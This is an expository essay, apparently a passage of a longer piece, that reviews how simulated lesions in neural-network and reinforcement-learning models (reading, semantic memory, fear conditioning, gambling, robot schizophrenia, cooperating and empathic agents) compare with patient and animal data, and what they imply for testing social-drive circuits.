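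The most persuasive result may be that a single simulated lesion produced two-step reading errors, which the modellers were not looking for. Some patients make such errors, reading SYMPATHY as "orchestra", for example, presumably by way of "symphony". Researchers had generally assumed that this takes two separate impairments. In the simulations, damage on the input side could turn PLAN into something close to the meaning of FLAN, which the undamaged output side then turned into the word "tart". Nobody had adjusted the lesion to produce such errors, unlike Prasad's compulsive checking, which appeared in a graded form only on the third attempt.

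Three patients do not match the networks. In reading, they make semantic errors but no purely visual ones, while every network with a speech output confused words that look or sound alike after damage at nearly every site. Plaut and Shallice suggest that these patients may notice such errors and suppress them, or that they may be extreme cases within the range of outcomes that random damage produces. Either could be true, but the second explanation is a little too convenient because it could account for almost any individual patient.

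Plaut and Shallice said their simulations gave strong evidence that a damaged system will show the deep dyslexic pattern if it has distributed representations, learning by gradual correction, attractors, and richer meanings for concrete words. They did not claim that these properties are necessary for the pattern, though they thought it plausible that people have them.

Semantic and visual errors can occur together without an injury. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that healthy people make both kinds of error when they try to recognise degraded words, and that the network does too when its input is degraded. A comparable control for a social agent would blur an intact agent's view of its partner. If the intact agent then failed in the same way as a lesioned one, that kind of failure could not show that the circuit was faulty.

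### Concrete and abstract words

People with deep dyslexia usually read concrete words such as TABLE better than abstract words such as JUSTICE. One known patient, CAV, showed the reverse, failing on MILK and TREE but reading EVIDENCE and INFERIOR. Together, these patterns look like a double dissociation, and one explanation was that the brain stores the meanings of concrete and abstract words in separate places.

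Plaut and Shallice tested an alternative with 20 pairs of words that differed by one letter, such as TART and TACT. They assumed that concrete words have richer meanings, and gave them an average of 18.2 features each, compared with 4.7 for abstract words. Both kinds of word passed through every part of the new network, which had a direct pathway from spelling to meaning, a clean-up loop and a speech output. Plaut and Shallice made 50 random lesions at each site and severity. The table compares some of the results with two patients' scores, as percentages of words read correctly.

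| Reader | Concrete | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Patient KF | 73 | 14 |
| Network with 20% of the connections from letter units to intermediate units removed | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| Patient CAV | 36 | 55 |
| Network with 70% of the connections from meaning units to clean-up units removed | 28.4 | 42.7 |

Concrete words survive damage to the direct pathway because their many features strongly engage the clean-up loop, which can repair a poor first version of the meaning. Abstract words have too few features to get much help from the loop. Damage to the loop removes the support that concrete words depend on, while the direct pathway can still handle many abstract words alone. Plaut and Shallice found this advantage for abstract words only when they removed half or more of the connections to or from the clean-up units. At moderate severity, the two kinds of word did about equally well, so testing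 only moderate lesions would have missed the effect.

The advantage for concrete words comes largely from the features that the modellers assigned. Other results were less directly built in. Abstract words produced a higher proportion of visual errors than concrete words (41.4 against 36.4 per cent), as they do in some patients. Wrong answers also tended to be more concrete than the printed word after damage to the direct pathway, and more abstract after severe damage to the loop. CAV's visual errors were mostly more abstract than the printed words, as the model predicts, but he made no more semantic errors than would be expected by chance, which the model does not predict. Plaut and Shallice call the match with him suggestive rather than conclusive.

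### Living and non-living things

Similar reasoning applies to patients who seem to have lost a whole category of knowledge. One patient, JBR, who had survived a brain infection, identified 6 per cent of pictured living things and 90 per cent of non-living ones. JBR could explain that a briefcase is a small case for carrying papers, but could say nothing about a parrot. Another patient, VER, showed the opposite pattern after a large stroke in the left hemisphere. VER correctly matched spoken words to pictures for 86 per cent of animals, 96 per cent of flowers and 63 per cent of objects.

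In *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (1991), Farah and McClelland asked whether a selective loss of knowledge about living things requires a separate store for that knowledge. Elizabeth Warrington and her colleagues had suggested that it might not. People tell a leopard from other big cats mainly by how it looks, and a desk from other furniture mainly by what it is for. Damage to visual knowledge might therefore impair knowledge of living things most.

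Farah and McClelland had 42 students read dictionary definitions to estimate the difference. Half the students underlined words about appearance, and the other half underlined words about what the thing does or is for. Living things averaged 2.68 visual descriptions and 0.35 functional ones, a ratio of 7.7 to 1. Non-living things averaged 1.57 and 1.11, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. The result supported only half of the suggestion, because even non-living things had more visual descriptions than functional ones.

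These ratios were enough for damage to impair one category more than the other in a simulated memory that had visual units and functional units, but no part reserved for either category. Damage to the visual units mainly impaired knowledge of living things, and damage to the functional units mainly impaired knowledge of non-living things. Rough arithmetic suggests why. Visual descriptions make up 88 per cent of the combined count for living things and 59 per cent for non-living things, so losing all visual knowledge would hurt both categories, but living things more. Functional descriptions make up the remaining 12 per cent for living things and 41 per cent for non-living things, so losing those would reverse the order.

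The imbalance between visual and functional features cannot alone explain why many of these patients have also lost some functional knowledge of living things. One patient could identify only 58 per cent of animals from non-visual clues such as "king of the jungle", which healthy people had rated as easy. The simulation reproduced this loss of functional knowledge after damage to the visual units alone, so the loss need not be evidence for a separate store of knowledge about animals. In the model, the parts of a memory support one another's activity. An animal's few functional features depend on its many visual ones, and become hard to activate when damage removes them.

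A match of this kind does not show how widespread the damage is. Devlin, Gonnerman and Andersen built a network that also grouped its units by type of feature and had no areas for particular categories. Both widespread damage, like that of Alzheimer's disease, and localised damage produced category-specific impairments. Their model also shows how the partly random damage in Alzheimer's, combined with the structure of the memory, can produce impairments that differ between patients and between categories over time. Anyone lesioning a social agent could also weaken the whole circuit slightly and check whether this produces the deficit they had attributed to one component.

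### Double dissociations from one system

Damage in two different places in the reading network produced the two opposite deficits. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined this result in detail because it challenges a common inference. When two patients show opposite deficits, researchers often conclude that each has lost a different module, or self-contained component with its own job. McClelland and Lupyan explain in their *Commentary on Thomas* that researchers using this inference would conclude that the network has separate modules for abstract and concrete words, although it has no such modules.

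The network does have two distinct pathways, though, and Plaut and Shallice acknowledged that they were assuming the same of the brain. So the double dissociation is good evidence that the system has parts that can fail separately. But it is misleading about what those parts do, since one produces a first version of a meaning and the other cleans it up. Byrnes's circuit could lead to a similar mistake. If arousal amplifies everything good or bad, a lesion that weakens arousal might first show up as a loss of compassion, and an experimenter could conclude that the lesion had damaged a part that exists only for compassion.

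Random damage to the same pathway could also produce either deficit. This is the main argument of Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. They obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and attribute them to the tails of a bell curve. Suppose that 1,000 random lesions affect two abilities equally on average, and that the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 lesions will then favour the first ability by more than 20 points, and about 23 will favour the second by more than 20. Picking one case from each end would produce a striking double dissociation. Clinical reports may involve some selection of this kind, because unusual patients are more likely to be written up. Researchers running simulations can avoid it by reporting every lesion.

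Network size also matters. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* describes experiments with small networks that learned two tasks, and considers how the results would scale up to more realistic networks. In 1995, John Bullinaria and Nick Chater explored this question by training networks on items that followed a rule and items that broke it. In small networks, damage could impair either kind of item and spare the other. In larger networks, this double dissociation disappeared, and the items that followed the rule were consistently more robust. Bullinaria and Chater concluded that some of the dissociations had been artefacts of the networks' small size.

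A simplified example shows how such an artefact can arise. Suppose a network has 20 intermediate units and, by an accident of training, ten matter mainly for one task and ten for the other. If an experimenter removes four at random, all four will come from the same group about 9 per cent of the time, which harms one task and largely spares the other. If the experimenter removes the same fraction, 40 units, from a network of 200 divided the same way, the chance that all of them come from one group is less than one in a trillion, and the split will usually be close to 20 and 20.

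Chater later argued that each link between a deficit and the structure of the mind has to be judged separately. For Byrnes's circuit, that judgement may differ between the innate and the learned parts. He proposes only a few innate signals, each with a fixed role, so removing one is a specific change that leaves little to chance. The short-term predictors are learned, and a programmer would probably begin with small ones to save computing time. Random damage to small predictors could produce the artefact that Bullinaria and Chater found. An experimenter could check by removing the same fraction of predictors of several sizes and seeing whether the dissociation fades in the larger ones.

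## Damaged fear and decision circuits in models and robots

Modellers have also damaged simulated circuits for learning fear and for weighing rewards against losses. These circuits are closer than reading networks to the social-drive circuits Byrnes proposes, which are supposed to make some outcomes matter. No outcome is good or bad for a reading network, even when it misreads a word. One of the fear and decision models led to a prediction about brain damage that its makers then tested in rats.

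### Two routes to the amygdala

To study how animals learn fear, neuroscientists play a rat a tone and then give its feet a mild electric shock. After some repetitions, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and changes its blood pressure. The sound reaches the amygdala by two routes from the auditory thalamus, a relay for hearing. One runs straight to the amygdala, and the other passes through the auditory cortex, which analyses sounds in more detail.

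Romanski and LeDoux (1992), in *Equipotentiality of thalamo-amygdala and thalamo-cortico-amygdala circuits in auditory fear conditioning*, tested whether rats need both the direct route from the thalamus to the amygdala and the route through the cortex to learn to fear a tone. They destroyed the auditory thalamus on one side of each rat's brain, so that only the other side could carry the sound. On the intact side, they cut the direct route, the cortical route or both. Only the rats with both routes cut failed to learn to fear the tone.

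In 1995 Jorge Armony, Joseph LeDoux and two colleagues published a network with the same layout. It has separate groups of units for the thalamus, the cortex and the amygdala, connected according to the known anatomy of the rat. The network first receives a range of tones, then one tone paired with a signal that represents the shock. Its learning rule strengthens connections between units that are active together. According to *Emotional Circuits and Computational Neuroscience* (Fellous, Armony and LeDoux, 2002), training changed which tones the thalamus and amygdala units responded to, much as it does in real neurons.

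The modellers then removed the cortical route and measured how far the fear spread to other tones. A rat that has learned to fear one pitch also fears similar pitches, though less. The lesion made no difference to this spread in the model, although a rat without the cortex might be expected to fear a much wider range if the cortex supplies the detail. Armony, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues (1997), in *Stimulus generalization of fear responses*, reported the same result in rats with damage to the auditory cortex.

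They suggest that the direct route may manage this by population coding, in which many imprecise units together carry fairly precise information. Some invented numbers show how that could work. Suppose five thalamus units respond most to tones 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on some scale of pitch, and each loses a quarter of its full response for every step away from its favourite tone. Tone 6 then activates the middle unit fully and its two neighbours at half strength. If the shock strengthens each unit's connection to the amygdala in proportion to its activity, the amygdala's response to tone 6 will be

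1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5

The same sum gives 1.0 for tone 8 and 0.25 for tone 10. Fear peaks at the right pitch and falls off on both sides, although every unit responds to tones up to three steps from the one that excites it most.

This case is unusual because, according to Fellous and colleagues, the model predicted the result before an experiment verified it. When Plaut and Shallice damaged their networks, they already knew what deep dyslexic patients do. The evidence for the order is the modellers' own account, since Fellous's two co-authors are Armony and LeDoux, and the 1997 paper presents the simulation and the rat experiment together. The modellers also knew from the 1992 experiment that rats without the cortical route can learn the fear, so the new part of the prediction was that the fear would stay equally specific. A prediction of no change is also easier to confirm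 than most, because a noisy measurement or a small group of rats can hide a real difference.

The success is weaker evidence for the two-route design than it might be. Lowe, Humphries and Ziemke (2009), in *The dual-route hypothesis*, rebuilt the network, took it apart, and found that a "trivially minimal" version learned to respond to the tone paired with a shock without two routes, although a modified version that kept both routes learned a stronger response. An experimenter who wants to credit a match to a particular design should therefore also test whether a simpler version of the model produces the same match. The original result itself seems computationally sound. Caspar and Moore (2025), in *[Re] An anatomically constrained neural network model of fear conditioning*, programmed the 1995 network again from its published description. In the journal's public review, one reviewer wrote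 that they had confirmed the original results, and two reviewers ran the code and obtained the same figures as the article.

Later experiments on rats give the cortex a larger role. The Champalimaud Foundation's *Neural Mechanisms of discriminative auditory fear conditioning*, a description of a research project in Lisbon, reports that rats can learn to fear a sound with either route alone but need both to discriminate normally between a tone that precedes a shock and one that does not. This need not contradict the 1997 result, because learning that one tone is dangerous and another is safe is a different task from learning about one tone and then hearing others close to it in pitch. But it does mean that the model's prediction held for a fairly narrow test.

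The effect of damage also depends on whether it comes before or after learning. Romanski and LeDoux made their lesions before the rats learned the fear. Boatman and Kim, as described by Grosso and colleagues (2015), made theirs afterward. Cutting the direct route severely weakened the fear, while cutting the cortical route abolished it. Perhaps an intact rat comes to rely mainly on the cortex, while a rat that loses the cortical route before learning manages without it. If so, the same damage does almost no harm before learning but severe harm after it. Damage to Byrnes's circuit could follow this pattern if the circuit has a spare route.

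This comparison includes no human patient. The model lost its cortical route but kept its amygdala, so the result does not apply to people who have lost the amygdala. The model also simulates only how a fear is learned. Fears fade when the tone keeps coming without a shock, and they can return in a different setting. Duggins and Eliasmith (2024), in *A scalable spiking amygdala model that explains fear conditioning*, include both effects in a more detailed simulation that reproduces the amygdala's subdivisions. The 1995 network lacks these effects, so it would be an incomplete healthy agent for studying how anyone loses a fear, whatever it got right about specificity.

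### Phineas Gage and the card game

*Descartes' Error*, by the neurologist Antonio Damasio, begins its account of Phineas Gage in 1848, when he was a 25-year-old construction foreman on a railway in Vermont. An explosion drove an iron bar through the front of Gage's head. He survived, but according to *Week 6* (2008), a set of seminar notes, people who had thought him reliable and level-headed now found him impulsive and profane. Damasio saw a similar change in modern patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area in the lower middle of the frontal lobes. These patients reasoned normally in many tests but made ruinous decisions in their own lives.

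Damasio proposes that the body helps people choose. When an option has turned out badly before, thinking of it brings back some of the unpleasant bodily reaction, which steers the person away from it. He calls these signals somatic markers and thinks the damaged area is needed to connect them to the options.

His group tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task, in which the player draws cards from four decks. In the two bad decks, every card wins $100, but occasional penalties total $1,250 per ten cards, for a net loss of $250. In the two good decks, every card wins only $50, but the penalties total $250 per ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks, while the patients tend to keep drawing from the bad ones.

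In *Spiking Phineas Gage* (2004), Wagar and Thagard turned this explanation into GAGE, a network whose units fire brief pulses as neurons do. The simulated ventromedial prefrontal cortex links an option to its remembered consequences and, with the amygdala, revives the feeling that went with them. Both regions send signals to the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain. It lets a signal influence the decision only if information from the hippocampus about the current situation supports it.

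Wagar and Thagard then removed the contribution of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The intact network favoured the good decks. In the damaged network, the amygdala still responded to an immediate win, but the model no longer reactivated the emotional response to later losses, so it favoured the bad decks, as the patients do.

This matches the direction of the preference, but a small calculation suggests that such a match requires little. If a player values a card at its win minus its average penalty multiplied by a weight w, a bad card is worth 100 − 125w and a good card is worth 50 − 25w.

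| Weight on penalties (w) | Bad card | Good card | Preferred deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25 | 25 | Good |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | Neither |
| 0.3 | 62.5 | 42.5 | Bad |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | Bad |

A player who loses just over half of the concern for penalties will prefer the bad decks. The same happens if w stays at 1 but wins feel more than twice as good as they should. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from the choice of deck whether a player is blind to losses or greedy, and GAGE's lesion covers only blindness to losses. Offering decks with equal wins and different penalties could separate the two. The greedy player would choose the decks with smaller penalties, while a player with w = 0 would have no preference.

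The clinical pattern had been in print for ten years when Wagar and Thagard chose which damage to simulate, and the theory they programmed had been devised to explain it. GAGE shows that the theory can run as a program and produce the expected preference. Unlike the fear model, which predicted results in rats that had not yet been tested, GAGE made no predictions about untested patients.

Later work also raised doubts about the target. Damasio's group had reported that healthy players begin to choose well before they can say why, which would be consistent with a hidden bodily signal guiding them. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions during the game and found that most who chose well could already say which decks were better. Healthy players may therefore be acting on what they know, although this does not rule out bodily signals.

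A study by Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) is harder to reconcile with the simulated lesion. In the usual card order, the bad decks give large wins first and losses later, so players learn to prefer those decks and then have to switch. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients may have trouble abandoning a preference they have already formed, rather than trouble foreseeing consequences.

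If that is right, GAGE reproduced the patients' choices but through the wrong fault. The rearranged game would be a good test of the model. A network that ignores penalties should keep choosing the bad decks wherever the penalties fall, whereas one that is merely slow to change its choices should recover. This result appeared a year after Wagar and Thagard's paper, so they could not have known about it. It still shows the risk of fitting a lesion to one task, because the explanation for the patients' behaviour on that task was unsettled.

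GAGE also leaves out most of what made Gage famous. Its card task involves no other person, so the network cannot reproduce offensive or unreliable behavior toward others. Malcolm Macmillan, a historian of psychology who traced the surviving records, argued that the evidence about Gage's character is thin and that Gage recovered enough to drive stagecoaches in Chile for several years. Those later years may be as informative for a theory of social drives as the injury, but the network cannot reproduce such a recovery because it permanently loses connections and learns nothing afterwards.

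### A robot with noisy connections

Some computer models of psychiatric conditions have no healthy version. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* describes PARRY, a program that Kenneth Colby created in 1972 to converse like a person with paranoia. Colby built it to behave as if others were persecuting it, so the symptoms were part of the design, as they were in Fu's written description of Bailey.

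In *Spontaneous Prediction Error Generation in Schizophrenia*, Yamashita and Tani (2012) started with a working network, trained to control a humanoid robot about 50 cm tall that handled a block on a table. The robot had to move the block three times, up and down if it was on the left and backward and forward if it was on the right. An experimenter switched the block's position at unpredictable moments.

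The network has 142 units. One hundred of them deal with the angles of the arm joints and the position of the block. Thirty "fast" units come to represent parts of movements, and ten "slow" units, whose activity changes far more gradually, put these parts in order. The last two hold the current intention, meaning which of the two tasks the robot is doing. (The experimenters fixed the values of these two units during training, so they could later read the robot's intention directly.)

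At each step, the network predicts what the robot will sense next, and the predicted joint angles serve as commands to the arms. If someone has moved the block, the predictions are wrong. The network then adjusts its two intention units to reduce the error over the last 25 steps, and the robot soon switches to the other task.

After training, Yamashita and Tani fixed all the connections and added random noise to those between the slow and the fast units. They ran 30 trials at each level of noise. With mild noise, the robot's behaviour still looked normal, but bursts of prediction error appeared although nobody had moved the block, and the network's intention sometimes switched in response. With severe noise, the robot froze in one posture or repeated the same action many times. Corrections for the false errors had driven the network into an attractor, a stable state that it could not leave,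 like those in the reading networks.

Yamashita and Tani compare the freezing and repetition to the behaviour of people with advanced, chronic schizophrenia. They compare the hidden errors of the mild condition to patients' feeling, common early in the illness, that something they cannot identify is wrong. They suggest that the unprompted changes of intention resemble a patient's feeling that an outside force is controlling their actions.

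The comparison is better for freezing than for the milder symptoms. Observers can see freezing in both the robot and a patient, but the robot cannot report feelings. The match with the milder symptoms therefore depends entirely on the assumption that a burst of error in the network would feel strange to a person. Yamashita and Tani did not give the block task to patients or fit the network to patient data, and they say the model's level of detail allows only abstract conclusions.

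The researchers knew the symptoms beforehand and took the idea of a poor connection between the front and back of the brain from earlier theory and clinical work. This limits the test, but the robot is still a better one than PARRY because its freezing followed from the noise and the rule for reducing errors, and nobody programmed it directly. *Neurorobotic Models of Neurological Disorders*, a review, also counts the model's placement of a fault spread across a network in a real physical environment as a strength.

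But the lesion is less specific than the theory. Noise that is equally likely to raise or lower a connection leaves its average strength unchanged, so it corrupts the signals between the levels without weakening the link. Yamashita and Tani chose noise because it was among the simplest ways to simulate a disconnection. They report no runs in which they weakened or cut the connections, or added the same noise elsewhere in the network. Without noise elsewhere as a comparison, it is hard to know whether freezing reflects a fault between intentions and movements or would happen in this kind of network whenever enough connections are wrong. They varied only the strength of the damage, but conclude that its strength and location could explain why symptoms vary.

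The robot also lacks many features of the clinical condition, including hearing voices, emotional flatness, withdrawal from other people, and the usual onset in late adolescence or early adulthood. The network stops learning after the damage, whereas patients live with the condition for years and adapt to it.

Yamashita and Tani suggest that the same mechanism might help to explain autism, obsessive compulsive disorder and attention deficit disorder, which is a broad claim for one kind of noise. *A Neurorobotics Simulation of Autistic Behavior Induced by Unusual Sensory Precision* (2018) cites their experiment as a precedent but instead disturbs the precision that a robot's network assigns to its senses. Repetitive behaviour is a diagnostic feature of autism and also a symptom in some people with schizophrenia, so a robot that repeats itself could count as a success for either model. To tell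 the models apart, an experimenter would have to give both damaged robots tasks on which people with the two conditions perform differently.

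## Damaged artificial agents that interact with one another

Researchers have recently begun to train pairs of interacting artificial agents, either damaging one agent after training or leaving out a social component from the start. These agents are still very simple, but their failures can involve another agent, unlike those of a network that misreads words or a robot that freezes over a block.

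### A chaser that loses its partner

When two animals interact, some of their brain activity rises and falls together. Zhang, Phi and colleagues asked whether this also happens in artificial agents in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (2025). They first recorded from pairs of mice, in a part of the frontal cortex that helps to regulate social behaviour. The two mice shared about 30 per cent of the variation in activity among neurons that inhibit other neurons, and about 5 per cent among neurons that excite others. When a solid board separated the mice, the researchers found no significant shared activity.

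The artificial agents, a chaser and an explorer, move around a grid of 10 by 10 squares. The explorer earns reward for reaching new squares. The chaser earns reward for exploring and for colliding with the explorer. Each agent sees only the 7 by 7 squares around it and has its own network of 256 units. Zhang and colleagues trained ten pairs from different random starting points, for 20,000 rounds of 4,000 steps. The chasers moved at random at first and eventually learned to pursue the explorers.

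To find shared activity, the researchers searched for weighted sums of the chaser's units and the explorer's units, one for each agent, that varied together as strongly as possible. They then searched for further pairs of sums, each at right angles to the earlier ones. They call these sums shared dimensions. Trained pairs of agents had significantly more of them than pairs that earned nothing for collisions.

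The lesion removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from the chaser's network at the point where it turns activity into a move. Suppose, for example, that the network had only two units, with activities of 3 and 1, and that the shared dimension was an equal mix of both. The shared part would be 2 in each unit, and removing it would leave 1 and −1. Only the difference between the units could then affect the next move.

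In 100 new episodes, the damaged chasers collided with explorers significantly less often, kept them in view for less of the time and stayed further away. In the main text, the researchers call the loss of social behaviour substantial but give no figure, so it is hard to tell how much pursuit survived. A sham lesion, which removed 25 random components that did not overlap with the shared ones and accounted for about the same amount of variation, caused no significant decline.

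UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, a summary from the researchers' university, calls this direct evidence that synchronised patterns cause social interaction, but the lesion does not quite show that, because the shared dimensions also carry information about what the partner is doing. A chaser that cannot use this information will lose the explorer even if synchrony has no effect of its own. To separate the two effects, a lesion would have to desynchronise the networks but leave each with a good record of the other's position.

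Zhang and colleagues also report little about what the lesion spared. They counted the new squares that healthy chasers explored, but for damaged chasers they report only the three social measures. A chaser that had become worse at moving in general would also collide less often. The sham lesion makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because two sets of components can vary by the same amount and still differ in how much they influence the next move.

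One of the study's controls comes closer to damaging a drive, although the researchers do not call it a lesion. They trained some pairs with no reward for collisions and no view of the partner, and the chasers in these pairs did not pursue anyone. When unrewarded agents were given the same view as the social agents, or a view of the whole arena, they still had almost no shared dimensions, so seeing the partner was not enough to produce shared dimensions. Removing the reward before training amounts to early damage to a drive in an agent whose senses are intact.

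Zhang and colleagues found shared dimensions in three further games. One of these, Coins, would suit an experiment that lesions a social drive. Each agent has its own colour but can pick up coins of either colour. Every coin earns the agent 1, but taking a coin of the partner's colour also subtracts 2 from the partner's reward. With ordinary training, agents take every coin they can. Suppose an agent's reward also included its partner's reward, multiplied by a weight w. Taking a coin of the partner's colour would then be worth 1 − 2w, ignoring any later consequences, and the agent would leave it alone if w were above 0.5. An experimenter could train an agent with a high w, lower w in steps, and record the value at which the agent starts taking its partner's coins.

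### Agents that have to act together

The same laboratory has also studied cooperation. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put two mice on either side of a transparent divider. Both mice received water if they poked their noses into their own ports at nearly the same time. The researchers shortened the permitted gap from 3 seconds to 0.75 seconds over 30 daily sessions, and by the end 76 per cent of the pairs coordinated better than chance. The mice coordinated less well when the divider was opaque, so they were using information about each other and not just poking at a regular pace.

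The artificial version has two agents in a divided arena, and they must poke within two steps of each other. Their reward over a run is

4 × correct trials − 0.5 × misses − 0.1 × steps

where a miss is a poke that the partner did not match in time. The agents learned to wait. If the partner was still far from its port, an agent that had nearly reached its own would pause or step back.

This formula has no term for how the partner is doing. During training, each network learned to predict more reward when its partner poked, but only because the partner's poke helped to bring water. When the agents could earn water independently, a partner's poke did not change the prediction. These agents therefore resemble the one in the first section that shares food only because its partner will share tomorrow. Damaging them can show how they coordinate, but it cannot remove concern for each other, because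 they have none.

Jiang and colleagues then looked for units involved in the decision to wait or to poke. "Hold" units were more active when the agent was near its port and the partner was far away, while "proceed" units were more active when both were near. The researchers removed up to 20 units of one kind, or the same number at random. In mice, they used a drug to silence neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The table compares the results.

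| Damage | Correct trials | Misses | Total pokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents: hold units removed | Fewer | More | Little change |
| Agents: proceed units removed | Fewer | No increase | 73% fewer |
| Agents: random units removed | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Mice: anterior cingulate silenced | Fewer | No significant change | No significant change |

Removing random units had little effect, even when the researchers removed enough of them to match the variation carried by the hold and proceed units. The amount of damage alone is therefore unlikely to explain the loss of cooperation.

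Removing the two kinds of unit produces something like a double dissociation, but the evidence from the hold units is stronger. Agents that lost the proceed units made no extra misses, which is not surprising because they had almost stopped poking and so had few chances to miss. Prasad's "depressed" agent had the same problem. Agents that lost the hold units poked about as often as before but at the wrong moments, so they had lost the ability to wait and not the ability to poke.

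The silenced mice match neither kind of damaged agent. They poked roughly as often as before, unlike agents without proceed units, and they did not miss more often, unlike agents without hold units. This need not count against the model, because the drug silenced many kinds of neuron at once. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the role of particular kinds of neuron in mice. A fairer comparison would be to remove some hold and some proceed units from the same agent and check whether it behaves more like the mice.

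The mice went through a wider range of tests than the agents. Silencing the region did not reduce their general preference for company or make them more anxious in an open space, so the deficit was fairly specific to coordination. Success fell when the researchers used light to silence the region for one second just before a poke, but silencing it just after a poke did not affect the following trials. UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* says that the silencing proved the region essential for coordinated behaviour, which is a little strong, since cooperation declined but did not disappear.

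*Learning to work with others*, a thesis from the same university, appears to describe the same experiment with agents, so it should not count as an independent replication. But it adds a design that would be useful for later lesion experiments. The new agents have two "attention heads", components that select which parts of the scene the network uses. Without instruction, one head came to concentrate on the partner and the other on the surroundings. Removing each head in turn would test this division. If it is as clean as it looks, an agent without the partner head should still find water but fail to coordinate.

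### Seeing a need and being moved by it

The agents described so far had no stake in how their partners fared. In some conditions of Yoshida and Man (2024), *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, the partner's hunger enters an agent's reward at half weight. The food-sharing game described in the first section is the simplest of the paper's three games, and the other two require more effort from the helper.

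In one setting, the partner is stuck at the left end of a corridor with five positions, and the food is at the right end. The agent has to fetch food, carry it to the partner instead of eating it, and hand it over. In the other setting, both agents roam an open field and either can be injured. An injured agent cannot move and slowly starves unless the other brings it food. In both settings, agents learned to help only when they had the half-weight term. Being able to observe the partner's energy was not enough. In one recorded sequence, an agent with the term collected food and revived its immobile partner.

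The field result is more informative than the corridor result. The trapped partner in the corridor has nothing to offer in return, so a selfish agent has no reason to feed it. In the field, a companion that stays alive could come to the rescue later, which might in principle have made helping worthwhile even for a selfish agent. The agents did not discover this benefit, perhaps because it was too rare to learn from. Each agent had only a 0.0005 chance of an accident per step while both could move.

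Until this point, the simulation had given the agent its partner's hunger level directly. Yoshida and Man removed this shortcut in their 2025 paper. Each agent shows an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computes from its energy. The same network produces both agents' expressions, much as members of one species share a set of facial muscles. The agent learns to infer its own energy from its own expression, using a component that Yoshida and Man call a self-decoder. It then applies the decoder to its partner's expression, and the decoded hunger becomes part of its reward.

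This is the closest existing test of the idea behind Byrnes's concept finder, which also learns from a person's own body and is then applied to other people. It is an easier case, though, because the agent receives its own expression and its partner's as separate inputs, so it does not need Byrnes's shifts of attention to avoid confusing the two.

Yoshida and Man also ran versions in which the decoder kept its random starting connections and never learned. The table shows the average number of steps both agents stayed alive in the corridor over 20 runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval.

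| What the agent has | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded view of the partner's energy only | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Half-weight term only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An agent in the corridor loses 0.003 units of energy per step, and a run ends when either agent is more than 1 unit away from the ideal level. A partner that starts at the ideal level and never eats therefore lasts about 333 steps. The runs in the top row are about that long, so those agents probably gave their partners almost nothing. Training the decoder made little difference to them.

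In the bottom row, the untrained decoder cut survival by more than half, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The middle row is less clear because its intervals overlap.

The damage in the bottom row arose because the agent's reward depended on the meaningless output of an untrained decoder. Another version of the agent also received its partner's raw expression, from which it could have learned to recognise hunger by itself. With an untrained decoder, that version did no better, lasting 1,125 steps, because it had the information it needed to help but was still rewarded according to the decoder's output.

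Even so, agents with an untrained decoder kept their partners alive far longer than agents without the half-weight term. Yoshida and Man had not expected this, and they did not find it in the simpler food-sharing game. With 20 runs, an interval of ±791 implies a standard deviation of roughly 1,700 steps, which is larger than the average of 1,182. Since a run cannot be shorter than zero, most runs were probably short and a few very long. The long runs may have come from random decoders whose readings happened to get worse as the partner got hungrier, so that the agent was rewarded, roughly, for reducing its partner's hunger.

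These experiments come close to separating affective from cognitive empathy because they vary the partner's effect on the reward separately from the agent's view of the partner. But an agent with access to its partner's energy does not necessarily understand it, since a network may ignore a number that doesn't affect its reward. An experimenter could check by training a simple classifier to predict the partner's hunger from the activity of the agent's units. If the classifier failed, the "cognitive" agent would have little cognitive empathy.

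In the nose-poking agents, information about the partner accounted for more of the network's activity when the agents needed to cooperate than when they earned water independently. The agents had also had more training by then, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that an agent that never had a reason to care about its partner may learn less about it. If that holds for Byrnes's circuit, removing a social drive before learning would weaken cognitive empathy too, and the simulation would poorly match people with psychopathy who read others well. Removing the drive later, or only weakening it, might match them better.

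### Damage to knowledge and damage to a drive

The chaser without its shared dimensions and the agent without its hold units both lost something they had learned. A social-drive circuit, by contrast, is supposed to make certain outcomes rewarding in the first place. Either kind of damage may leave the agent failing to help, so the two can look the same on the first day.

Letting the agent continue learning should distinguish a lost drive to help from lost knowledge of which friends are in distress. The agent from the second section gains 0.4 by relieving a friend's distress and loses 0.2 through the effort. If it has lost the knowledge, a correct guess still earns 0.2 overall and a wasted effort still loses 0.2, so it can learn from the difference to recognise distress again. If it has lost the drive, helping loses 0.2 whether or not the friend was in distress, so with practice it learns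 only to stop helping.

The distinction is less clear when the drive depends on learned knowledge, as with Yoshida and Man's decoder and Byrnes's concept finder. An agent with a damaged decoder rewards itself for relieving the distress it perceives, even if nobody was in distress. More practice at helping would not correct this error. The agent would have to retrain the decoder on its own body, so an experimenter should report whether it could still do so after the lesion.

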